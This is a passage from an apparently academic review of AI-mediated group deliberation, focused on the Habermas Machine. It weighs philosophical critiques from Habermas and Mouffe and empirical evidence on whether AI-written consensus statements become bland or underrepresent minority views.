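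Anyone who argues has to suppose that agreement is possible in principle, but it doesn't follow that they should arrange the conversation to produce as much agreement as possible. Someone who says that 16-year-olds should vote because they pay tax is treating the listener as a person whom a good enough reason could persuade. Otherwise there would be no point in giving reasons, and the speaker might as well bargain or threaten. Similarly, two physicists who dispute a measurement both suppose that there is a right answer, but they wouldn't get closer to it by collecting as many signatures as possible on a joint statement.

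The texts support Volpe's reading. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, which Tessler and colleagues cite, Habermas says that people in a discourse must suppose that they could in principle reach a rationally motivated agreement, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough" (quoted on the blog Habermas-Rawls, *AI system named "Habermas Machine"*, 2024).

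Habermas is blunter in the 2022 article, where he complains that people often misunderstand his claim that political discourse aims at agreement. He says disputes get fiercer when participants care about being right. He judges public debate by the quality of the contributions rather than by consensus, which he calls "in any case unattainable". He requires consensus only on constitutional principles, because without it an outvoted minority would have no reason to accept majority decisions.

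The blog overstates the criticism when it says that no work by Habermas contains the claim that Tessler and colleagues attribute to him. They simplified his theory, but the claim has a basis in it. *Between Facts and Norms*, which Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, holds that laws are legitimate only if all citizens could assent to them in a properly constituted process of discussion. Universal agreement therefore remains a test of legitimacy in his theory, even though he doesn't expect actual debates to reach it.

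Habermas's theory also provides a defence of AI mediation. He distinguishes the public sphere, where opinions compete without end, from parliaments, courts and other bodies that have to reach decisions. According to the blog, he expects many conflicts to end in compromise or a majority vote. A group that asks a mediator for a text usually has something to decide, so it resembles a committee more than a public debate, and committees often draft compromises. Habermas would ask whether the members first had a real chance to say no to one another. A single private critique from each member gives them very little chance to do that.

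### Mouffe: every consensus leaves somebody out

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe criticised deliberative democracy itself, including Habermas's version, long before these systems existed. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000), she starts from the fact that people who all believe in liberty and equality disagree about what these require. She thinks reasoning can't settle such disagreements, and that changing sides is more like a conversion. Ending a discussion therefore always means making a decision that excludes some alternative. People who present the outcome as a rational consensus hide what they have excluded and avoid responsibility for excluding it.

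Mouffe wants political conflict to have limits. She distinguishes enemies, who try to destroy each other, from adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Mouffe argues that democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, which she calls moving from antagonism to agonism. On this view, an AI mediator is most dangerous when it works well, because readers of a fluent paragraph that begins "We believe" can't tell that anybody lost.

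Mouffe's account of Habermas fits poorly with Volpe's. She criticises Habermas for seeking a rational consensus that would put politics beyond dispute, but he wrote in a 2022 article that political disputes have "a fundamentally agonal character". He still thinks argument brings people closer to correct solutions, while Mouffe denies that questions of basic political value have a rational solution. Someone who objects to the Habermas Machine on Habermas's grounds therefore can't simply add Mouffe's as further support.

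Mouffe's claim about exclusion also applies to majority votes and court rulings, so it isn't a specific objection to AI mediators. They could be faulted for concealing dissent, but a mediator can avoid this by recording who dissented and what they wanted. Mouffe accepts compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation", and a group could treat its statement as one by setting a date to reopen the question.

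Dryzek and Niemeyer add that agonists need some agreement too. Mouffe rejects differences that involve subordinating some people to others, and she expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality. She calls this a "conflictual consensus". Since she accepts that politics needs some agreement, the dispute is about what people need to agree on.

### Palomo Hernández and Oleart: taking the politics out of public choices

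Zaghouani cites a paper by Alvaro Oleart and Nicolás Palomo Hernández for the charge that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems depoliticises them and bypasses the organisations that normally stand between citizens and the state. Palomo Hernández's solo article on the Habermas Machine shows how this might happen in practice.

The problem begins with the agenda, because the designers wrote the examples from which a model generated the questions. One example was whether horoscopes are good for people. Another was whether to "further" increase corporation tax, where "further" may imply that the tax has already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández suggests that topics such as regulating large technology companies were missing, and notes that one of those companies owns DeepMind. A model asked for "potentially divisive" questions will also tend to repeat old controversies and overlook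 what everyone takes for granted, although challenging such assumptions is a large part of politics.

The article also describes two requirements of a democratic public sphere: reflexivity, meaning that people can challenge anything, including the procedure, and fallibility, meaning that any result stays open to challenge. According to Palomo Hernández, the machine meets neither, because participants can't change the procedure and the design gives a group no way to conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. Participants also take part as isolated individuals, with no role for the parties, unions or campaigns that would carry a demand further.

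Some of these criticisms apply more to the experiment than to the tool. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could choose its own questions and that many of the criticisms also apply to other forms of organised deliberation. Palomo Hernández also concedes that the analysis relies on published descriptions, because the public has never had access to the machine. The claim that the machine must produce agreement is also too strong. Members can reject a statement, and after the first 2024 experiment, the members of about six in ten groups were still not all on the same side.

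A narrower version of the complaint still holds. The system always returns a statement, and members can rank the drafts but can't vote for having no statement. Adding "no joint statement" to every ballot would be an easy fix, because the voting rule would then choose that option whenever a majority preferred it to each of the drafts. The worry about what happens afterwards is harder to answer. The software doesn't force a council to treat the statement as the settled will of the people and close the matter, but a text presented as everyone's view makes it easier to do so.

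### Meta-consensus as a different target

Dryzek and Niemeyer reject the assumption in several of these objections that a group either agrees on an answer or has nothing in common. They divide a political preference into the values behind it, beliefs about what a policy would do, and the choice itself. People can agree on each of these directly or reach a meta-consensus, in which they still disagree but accept a shared account of what the disagreement is about.

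| Level | Simple consensus | Meta-consensus | For votes at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | The same values should come first | The other side's values are legitimate | Fairness to young workers and maturity of judgement both matter |
| Beliefs | The policy would have these effects | The other side's beliefs are credible | Voting early might or might not create a habit |
| Choice | This is what to do | These are the options | 16 for all elections, 16 for local ones, or 18 |

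Niemeyer and Dryzek argue in *The ends of deliberation* that genuine deliberation ought to produce meta-consensus. Meta-consensus also answers the demand that groups be able to act because, as Dryzek observes elsewhere, it makes a collective decision more manageable whether people then vote, bargain or hand the matter to someone else. Dryzek and Niemeyer also warn, as critics of AI mediation would, that somebody has to settle which values count as legitimate and which options are considered, and that a powerful group can win the argument at that stage.

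A mediator could in principle aim at this. Zaghouani proposes a design in which every draft includes at least one minority critique and a "tension" line that names a conflict the group hasn't resolved. The system picks the draft with the highest value of

α·endorsement + β·coverage + γ·diversity − δ·erasure

where coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity gives extra weight to minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives agree on acceptable ranges for the weights beforehand, and people can challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The proposal is a blueprint with no trial behind it. Since the terms add up, a popular draft can still win despite what it leaves out unless the group sets δ high. But it does show that rewarding endorsement alone is a design choice and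 not a necessity of AI mediation.

### One dispute, three texts

Suppose that three members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and two want to keep it at 18. A consensus text might read:

> We believe 16- and 17-year-olds should have a say in decisions that affect them. We support letting them vote in local elections, improving teaching about politics in schools, and holding a review after two elections before any wider change.

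A meta-consensus text for the same group might read:

> Three of us would lower the voting age and two would not. Those in favour care most about fairness to people who work and pay tax but cannot vote. Those against think that many 16-year-olds would vote as their parents or teachers do. We all see both concerns as legitimate. We disagree about whether voting early creates a lasting habit, and would accept turnout figures from places that have lowered the voting age as evidence. The options are 16 for all elections, 16 for local elections only, and 18.

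An adversarial text, closer to what Mouffe has in mind, might read:

> Those of us in favour say that 16-year-olds will live longest with what Parliament decides, and that adults who shut them out are protecting their own advantage. Those against say that voting belongs with the responsibilities of adulthood, and that nobody should give a share of power to people the law still treats as children. We voted three to two for a voting age of 16. The two who lost accept the vote, but they think it is wrong and will campaign to reverse it.

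The consensus text makes a definite proposal that a government could carry out, which neither of the others does as clearly. But a reader can't tell from it that the group was split, or whether the two opponents changed their minds or gave way. It no longer mentions keeping the age at 18, which they wanted.

The meta-consensus text keeps that option and gives the group two next steps, looking up the turnout figures and then voting. Mouffe might reply that its even tone is also a political choice. The text omits the accusation that adults are protecting their own advantage, perhaps because the accused wouldn't sign it, although for some supporters that accusation is the main point. The adversarial text includes the accusation and names the losers, but it does the least to help either side understand the other, and a group that has to keep working together may regret having written it.

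If members judged the three texts by how much they agreed with them, the adversarial one would do badly, since everyone rejects half of it. The consensus text would probably do best, so a mediator trained on such judgments would tend to produce consensus texts, even for a group that would have learned more from one of the others.

### What experiments could settle

Some of the disagreement is about values, which evidence can't settle. People can agree on every fact about a session and still differ on whether a group that discovers an irreconcilable conflict has succeeded, or on how much clarity about a conflict is worth giving up for a decision today. Mouffe's claim that basic political questions have no rational answer is philosophical, as is Habermas's view that argument brings people closer to correct answers. Whether a technology company should build the tools of public deliberation is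 partly a question about power, and showing that the tools work well wouldn't settle it.

Other parts of the case against can be tested. Sætra's suspicion that people judge machine-written text less harshly is simple to test. Researchers could show everyone the same statement, tell half of them that a person wrote it, and compare the ratings. If a group statement closes a question too early, members who receive one should be less willing to reopen the question when new evidence arrives than members of a group that received a record of its disagreement.

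The claim that endorsement can hide a failure of shared reasoning is testable too, because political scientists have a measure of meta-consensus, the Deliberative Reason Index. As Flechtner describes it, participants rate some 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few policy options, before and after they deliberate. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely the ratings correlate (c) and how closely the rankings do (p). On this scale 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. With n pairs in the group,

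DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |c − p|

Three people who rank the options identically but have unrelated views on the underlying considerations have a consensus without a meta-consensus. Each of the three pairs has p = 1 and c = 0, so each gap is 1 and the index is 1 − (2/3) × 3 = −1. If the group is instead two allies and an opponent who reverses both their ratings and their rankings, c and p are both 1 for the allies and both −1 for the other two pairs. Every gap is zero, so the index is 1, the highest possible score, although the group is still split.

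If the critics are right, AI mediation will raise group agreement but leave this index unchanged. The nineteen deliberations by human groups used to validate the index provide a comparison, since it rose reliably when deliberation went well. But in the second example, the opponent would get the same perfect score even while regarding the allies' values as contemptible, so researchers would have to ask separately whether members see one another's positions as legitimate.

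So far Flechtner has reported results only for groups made up entirely of AI agents. Across 1,980 runs with five agents each, the discussions matched human ones in courtesy and justification, but the index rose only slightly, and mostly on the more tractable questions. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Flechtner counts the Habermas Machine among the systems that assume language models can integrate different perspectives on their own, but people supply its opinions and vote on its drafts. Weak reasoning among simulated citizens is therefore little evidence of whether real ones understand each other better after using it.

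Mouffe makes the prediction with the highest stakes, that too much emphasis on consensus leads to apathy and drives people's passions into conflicts that democratic politics can't manage. Researchers could give some groups a consensus text and others an adversarial one, then record who comes back for another session or contacts a representative. But her claim is about what happens to whole societies when their main parties stop offering a real choice. Ordinary experiments with groups of five would miss such an effect, which might appear only after councils and governments had used AI mediators for years.

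## Whether statements that win wide approval say less

If the critics are right, a mediator that selects for approval will drift towards wording so bland that nobody objects to it. A bland statement has little content, so it gives readers little to dispute, check or act on. To test this, researchers need to measure content separately from approval.

### How to measure blandness

The most direct measure is specificity. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, score it from 0 to 3 on a scale adapted from research on how precisely statutes are worded. Applied to the minimum wage, the scale might look like this:

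| Score | What the statement offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clear stance | The wage should be fair. |
| 1 | A general direction | The minimum wage should go up. |
| 2 | One specified parameter | The minimum wage should rise to £15 an hour. |
| 3 | Several parameters that depend on each other | The minimum wage should rise to £15 in cities and £14 elsewhere, with an extra year for firms that have fewer than ten staff. |

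Concreteness is how far the words in a text refer to things people can see, hear or touch. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate it by averaging the words' scores from a published list of concreteness ratings, which covers about 40,000 English words on a scale of 1 to 5. A statement can be concrete without being specific, or the reverse. "Children need hot food" is concrete but leaves open which children and who pays, while "£15 an hour" is specific although nobody can touch an hourly rate.

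A third measure is the number of distinct claims per unit of text. Chen and colleagues approximate it by counting verbs (except auxiliaries), adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions per ten words. This is quick to automate, but a vague sentence can score higher than a specific one. "We warmly and sincerely value fair and respectful treatment" has seven such words out of nine, while "Employers should pay workers £15 an hour from April" has two out of nine. Counting the claims by hand is slower but avoids this problem. Either count must be divided by the text's length, because a long text can make more claims than a short one and still be padded.

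The last measure is how similar the statements are across groups. If ten groups with different opinions all receive nearly the same statement, it can't contain much that is particular to any of them. Researchers usually measure this similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

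None of these measures shows whether the blandness was avoidable. A rich consensus text would misrepresent a group that agrees on very little. The formal definition in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) requires a middle ground to be maximal, meaning that no stronger set of statements also meets the definition's other conditions. A set is stronger if it implies the proposed middle ground without being equivalent to it. If the members' demands don't contradict each other, the middle ground must include all of them. Everything in it must also come from something a member asked for, which would rule out the education campaign that DeepMind's 2022 system added to its statement on speed limits. By this standard, "the wage should be fair" is too weak for a group whose members all asked for at least £14 an hour, but it may be the best available text for a group that shares nothing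 more definite.

### Why approval and content are different scores

An employer who thinks £13 an hour is fair and a cleaner who thinks £16 is fair can both strongly agree that the wage should be fair, because that statement doesn't rule out any wage.

The same thing happens whenever one statement implies another. "The minimum wage should rise to £15" implies "the minimum wage should go up" if it is currently below £15, so anyone who accepts the first and reasons consistently also accepts the second. Removing a detail can therefore gain acceptances but never lose any. Ravi and colleagues ran a drafting exercise in which two groups of students reached similar levels of predicted support, although one group's statements acknowledged opposing views much less often.

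However, people can accept a statement without enthusiasm. Someone who wants £15 may accept "the wage should be fair" but rate it only 5 out of 7 because it doesn't specify an amount. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that more ambiguous statements received less strong agreement. Whether a mediator favours bland text therefore depends partly on how it uses people's reactions to choose a winning statement.

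Suppose three members of a five-person group rate a specific statement 6 out of 7 and the other two rate it 2, while all five rate a vague statement 5.

| Rule | Specific statement | Vague statement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 4.4 | 5.0 | Vague |
| Best result for the worst-off member | 2 | 5 | Vague |
| Ranked vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | Specific |

With these ratings, the specific statement needs support from more than half the group to win a ranked vote, more than three-quarters to win on average score, and everyone to win under the worst-off rule. The 2022 system used average scores and the Habermas Machine counts rankings, so the newer design is less likely to select the vague statement.

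This protection disadvantages the two dissenters, and it depends on a majority wanting the same specific thing. If five members each want a different wage and prefer the vague statement to anyone else's figure, every specific draft loses to the vague statement 4–1.

### What happens as groups grow

A second example, also with invented numbers, shows the effect of group size. Suppose each person accepts a certain claim with probability 0.9, independently of everyone else. The probability that all n members accept it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for a group of five and about 0.5% for a group of 50. To keep the chance at 59%, each person's probability of accepting the claim would have to rise to about 99% in a group of 50 and about 99.95% in a group of 1,000, and few claims that popular are worth stating.

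The independence assumption leaves out several things that affect how often groups agree. People who share a background or a news source tend to accept and reject the same claims, which makes unanimity more likely than the formula suggests. If the members of a group always accepted or rejected a claim together, the chance of unanimous support would stay at 90% however large the group was. Recruitment can have the opposite effect. If an assembly's organisers ensure that one member in ten comes from the dissenting side, a group of ten will never be unanimous, although the formula gives it a 35% chance. The assumption also ignores that the mediator can look for claims this particular group will accept, and that members can change their minds.

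The fall also results from requiring unanimity. If a claim needs approval from only four-fifths of the group, its chance of success rises with group size, from 92% with five people to 99% with 50. A large group can therefore have a detailed statement if it lets some members disagree with parts of it.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom helped build the Habermas Machine, also warned in January 2026 that extending its procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They say the statements were informative in small groups, but that this may not hold in much larger and more diverse ones. They see this as a problem of oversight, because nobody can easily check a statement against 1,000 opinions, and a system may then earn high ratings for text that only looks good.

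One remedy that Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the ten clusters. Each statement would draw on only ten texts, which would make it easier to check, and the more detailed table statements would stay on record. It is less clear that the final statement would be more substantive. A claim that one resident in ten rejects would still need the approval of the same thousand people, and at the later stages the mediator would work from statements in which it had already smoothed over disagreement. They have not tested the idea and call for trials.

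Other designers have avoided bland text by not asking for a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a way to produce a slate of several statements that together represent a population. According to a footnote, defining representation so that a person's claim to it could be spread across several statements would have led to "vague, inoffensive statements" of limited use. Its successor, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), uses a prompt that tells the model to write a short, strong opinion with one clear stance and a "VERY HIGH" level of detail, and a minimum length keeps out fragments. Each statement represents people who already think alike, so the slate shows well what a population thinks but doesn't provide a text that the whole population can sign.

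### What happened when AI agents joined the group

Chen and colleagues (September 2026) provide the most detailed measurements of how AI can change what a group agrees on. However, their AI agents were ordinary group members, and Chen and colleagues state that none acted as a mediator or facilitator.

The researchers formed groups of 24 from people at Chinese universities and AI agents based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read images. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired the members at random, and each member wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Members then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were, and higher scores earned the people more money. The people knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents there were.

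Chen and colleagues define consensus strength as the average similarity between the members' descriptions in the last round.

| Share of AI members | People | AI agents | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Consensus was slightly stronger in groups with a few AI agents, much weaker when agents made up a third or a half of the group, and strong again when they made up three-quarters. In the groups that were at least a third AI, the people moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards theirs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' first descriptions being much more alike than the people's, and to the agents changing their wording less afterwards. Further sessions in which a third of the members were AI support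 this explanation. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, consensus fell by another 9.6%, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. When the researchers used a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round, consensus strength rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

The groups with 12.5% and 75% AI members reached about the same level of consensus, but their descriptions were very different. A language model scored the last three measures in this table.

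| Measure | 12.5% AI | 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.72 |
| Ideas per ten words | 5.42 | 5.32 |
| Use of analogies with real things (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Treating the figure as a whole (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Describing an action (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The group with few AI members settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The near-disappearance of analogies is by far the most striking change. The fall in idea density is statistically significant but amounts to only one idea per hundred words. The geometric descriptions are more abstract and probably harder to remember, but they are not clearly blander, since someone who had never seen the figure might draw it more accurately from a list of its parts than from "a sitting rabbit".

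The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The experiment had only one group for each share of AI members, and every group described the same figure. Once a group has settled on a rabbit, its members keep writing about rabbits, so hundreds of descriptions may reflect a single chance choice early in the game. Another group with three AI agents might have settled on triangles. Only six people took part in the group with 75% AI members.

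The explanation also doesn't apply to mediation. Eighteen agents that start out alike can pull six people towards them by outnumbering them, but a mediator has no vote and its users aren't paid for matching its wording. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that mediators make statements more abstract.

It does show that a measure of convergence can miss a large change in content, since 0.75 and 0.73 are nearly the same. People in the group with 75% AI members agreed with the final description less than those in the group with 12.5%. Asking people whether they endorse a text can reveal a problem that measuring how far they have converged does not.

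### Do language models keep writing the same thing?

A mediator's drafts need to differ for the election between them to matter. If thousands of councils and committees use the same few models, their statements could also end up alike even when their members' opinions differ.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' answers vary when many answers would be acceptable. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster of answers compared it to a weaver. Using several models is one suggested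 remedy for artificial consensus, but Jiang and colleagues warn that it may not bring real diversity.

They also found that reward models predicted human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two equally good answers was better. A mediator's simulated election depends on predictions in such cases, although the Habermas Machine's reward model does take each person's opinion as input.

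Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these naturally score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown whether people's answers would have varied more.

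The re-examination also changes the findings on time metaphors. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used many other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind effect, but they leave open whether it exists.

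Their objection applies to mediators too. Two statements about the voting age will have similar embeddings because they share a topic, so a similarity score of 0.8 wouldn't show that either is bland. The fair comparison is with statements that people write on the same question.

A mediator that draws sixteen drafts from the same prompt would still have a problem if one idea dominates and many others are rare. If each draft has an 80% chance of taking the usual approach, all sixteen will take it only about 3% of the time. But an approach that appears in 1% of drafts will be missing from all sixteen about 85% of the time. The prompt includes the members' opinions, so unusual approaches should be more common when someone in the group holds an unusual view. Designers can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse, which contradicts the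 idea that only retraining would help.

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, made a creative-writing tool that steers a model away from its usual answers. It samples twelve answers to a request, finds the average of their embeddings and the phrases they share, and then generates text that avoids both. This made the answers 85% to 167% more diverse in meaning and cut stock phrases by 43% to 95%. Pushing the model too far made its answers less relevant, and a group statement that fails to reflect the group gains nothing from being unusual. For mediation, the method of measurement could be more useful than the tool. Researchers could have a mediator write twelve statements on a question without seeing any opinions, and then measure how far the real group statements are from the average of those twelve. If the distance is small, the mediator is mostly writing what it would have written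 without the opinions.

### What is known about mediators' own statements

No published study appears to have directly tested whether mediators' statements are bland, either by comparing their specificity with that of the participants' opinions or by counting how many of the participants' claims they keep. It also seems that no one has measured how the statements' content changes as groups get larger.

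Bakker and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they left some members' opinions out of the prompt. Those members agreed with the statement somewhat less, so it wasn't entirely generic. But a statement can be tailored to a group and still be vague, for instance by leaning towards the side most members favour. In the 2024 experiment, outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators. This counts against the charge of blandness, although the raters were giving an overall impression and the machine's statements were longer.

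The 2022 statement on speed limits gives a rough idea of what a direct measurement would involve. If each point a reader could dispute separately counts as a claim, the three opinions contain about fourteen claims in 123 words, or one every nine words. The statement contains about six in 63 words, or one every ten or eleven. Another reader might count a few more or fewer, but in this case the statement is hardly less dense than the opinions. It is less specific, because it omits the opinions' only figure, a limit of 30 mph, and calls for stricter enforcement without saying how much stricter.

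Compromises between writing styles also lose numbers. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines how language models reconcile conflicting instructions of equal authority, such as requests for a quantitative style and for plain language. Many of the resulting texts contained far fewer numbers than those written for the quantitative request alone. Any compromise would lose some numbers, but these texts were often closer to the plain style than to the quantitative one. Style instructions are different from opinions, so this is only an analogy.

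Two studies of AI in disputes come closer to this question but don't measure it directly. For *CC-Mediation* (2026), a collection of dialogues about cross-cultural conflicts, seven annotators judged whether the mediator's contributions were specific to the conversation or were reusable messages of peace. They rated 86% of 93 contributions as specific. But these were single turns in a dialogue, and they had already been selected for the dataset. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare the proposals that participants accepted with their initial positions. This measure could give bland proposals high scores, because a text close to the average of everyone's views can be fairly similar to all of them without containing any of their specific demands.

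Researchers could run a proper test with existing material. In the 2024 contest, the Habermas Machine and a human mediator wrote statements based on the same opinions, so researchers could score both on the specificity scale and count the claims in each. They wouldn't need many human raters, because when Ravi and colleagues had a language model apply their scale to twelve statements, its specificity scores closely matched those of the human coders (Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Testing the builders' worry about large groups would require new data. Researchers could give a mediator opinions from 5, 50 and 500 people on the same question and count the figures, conditions and named options left in each statement.

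## Whether minority views survive in the statement

A group statement can be detailed and still contain only what the majority wants. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone could present an AI-written consensus as unanimous, misrepresent the minority and use the text to justify actions the group hadn't really backed. The evidence on how minorities fare looks contradictory. In the 2024 experiments, the Habermas Machine's statements weighted minority opinions at least in proportion to their share of the group. A larger test of AI-written summaries in 2025 found that every model covered minority opinions less well than other opinions.

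### The minority's weight in the Habermas Machine's statements

Groups were divided at the start in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the three main experiments. To measure how far each statement leaned towards either side, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and statement into an embedding of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line through the embedding space from the "disagree" stance to the "agree" stance and recorded where each text fell along it. These position scores correlated with the participants' own ratings of the issue at r = 0.64, so they account for about 41% of the variation in the ratings.

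The researchers then treated each statement's score s as a mixture of the majority's score M and the minority's score m:

s = (1 − w) × M + w × m

Here w is the minority's weight, which Tessler and colleagues estimated across all the groups. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a matching weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions score 1 and the minority's score −1, this rise moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which is 7% of the distance between the two camps. The researchers infer that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision then moves partway toward the minority's view.

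A weight of 0.36 reflects the statement's overall position, not the share of its text that expresses the minority's view. A text that takes no side would score about 0 in this example, and the formula would give it a minority weight of 0.5. "Young people's views matter" could therefore get a higher minority weight than a statement that set out the objections to votes at 16 in full and then rejected them. So the rise after the critiques might come from adding the minority's arguments or from weakening the majority's. Members preferred the revised statements, which is some evidence against weakening, but the position scores alone can't show which happened.

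The line also shows only which side an opinion takes, so someone who sides with the majority for an unusual reason doesn't count as holding a minority view. In the 2022 speed-limit example, one person wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel and deaths. A statement could fall at exactly the right point on the line without mentioning any of these reasons.

Finally, the weights are averages. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that an average protects no particular group, since some minorities could have had no influence while others had twice their share. Tessler and colleagues report that 96% of the statements scored within the range of their group's opinions, but a statement that only repeated the majority's view would also fall within that range.

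### Which side gained members

People may leave the minority even when the statement is fair to it. Among rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32%, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues see the minority's gains as evidence that the statements didn't merely favour the majority, though they acknowledge that opinion moved towards the majority overall.

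These figures understate the imbalance. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it, so if everyone were equally likely to change sides, minorities would grow more often than majorities. Instead, majorities grew more often. Unless they gained mainly from neutral members, people in the minority were much more likely to change sides than people in the majority.

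Tessler and colleagues tested whether people's views had shifted because they kept reading statements that favoured the majority. They found no relationship between how far people shifted and the share of statements on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. They conclude that the content of the statements persuaded people, not repeated exposure to one side. This counts against a simple bandwagon effect, but the test relies on the same agree–disagree scale, so it can't show what in the content persuaded them. People in the minority may have read better arguments, or may just have noticed that they were outnumbered.

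### DeliberationBank: 18 models and one consistent gap

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset of opinions and human ratings of AI summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten topics, including tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five language models summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness, or how far the summary reflected their perspective.

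The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a given summary. They then used it to compare summaries by 18 language models. DeliberationJudge scores each quality from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the five-point scale.

One of the researchers' two definitions of "minority" relied on people's own judgment. For each of two topics, they recruited 1,000 new people and asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who said yes counted as the minority, and those who said no or weren't sure counted as the rest. All the models scored lower on representativeness for the minority than for the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, a question with two sides, and about 0.02 on the open question of how AI had changed people's lives.

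For the second definition, software picked out opinions whose embeddings were unlike the others. This made it possible to cover all ten topics, and the average gap was 0.036. Randomly chosen opinions showed a gap of only 0.001, so chance doesn't explain the result. The two definitions overlap by less than 10%, so two largely different sets of people fared worse, which makes the finding more robust. But the first definition relies on people's judgments of what others think, which are often wrong, and the second can pick out an opinion just because it is oddly phrased.

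A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and the largest gap, 0.08, is a little over 0.6 points. These are differences of degree, and the summaries did not simply erase the minority. The 0.036 gap associated with holding an unusual opinion is about half the gap between the best and worst of the 18 models, which differed by 0.072 on the average of all four qualities.

The researchers gave two models 500 or 1,000 opinions and checked whether those near the start or end of the list fared better. The scores went up and down without a clear trend. The paper's introduction lists "order bias" among the weaknesses it found, but the results in its appendix don't support that claim.

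The study's main weakness is that people in the minority never rated these summaries. The gaps are predictions by DeliberationJudge, whose scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48. That is far better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model tested as a judge, but it still allows large errors. An imprecise predictor's scores tend to stay close to the average, so the true gap could be larger. The judge may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary because its training data contained few of them, which would make the true gap smaller.

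### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies use different standards of fairness. Tessler and colleagues asked whether the minority's influence matched its share of the group. The DeliberationBank researchers asked whether a text reflected a minority member's opinion as well as anyone else's. A single text can meet the first standard and fail the second. In the earlier example, a statement that weights the minority in proportion to its size scores 0.42, which is 0.58 from the majority's position and 1.42 from the minority's. Even after the critiques, the statement is 0.72 from the majority and 1.28 from the minority.

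The right standard depends on what the text is for. A joint position on a yes-or-no question must fall between the two sides, so moving it closer to one moves it away from the other. A summary can describe both sides accurately, and adding a sentence about the minority doesn't make its account of the majority less accurate. So it is reasonable to expect summaries to cover everyone about equally well, and the DeliberationBank gap is a fault even if a proportional group statement would show one too.

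Critique rounds can't explain the whole contrast, because the Habermas Machine's first statements already gave minorities their proportional weight and the critiques then added to it. The rounds probably do help, since a minority has the most to object to, and the summaries in DeliberationBank had no critique round. But with 300 participants, a mediator would have to handle 300 critiques, and a small minority's objections could get lost among them, just as its opinions can.

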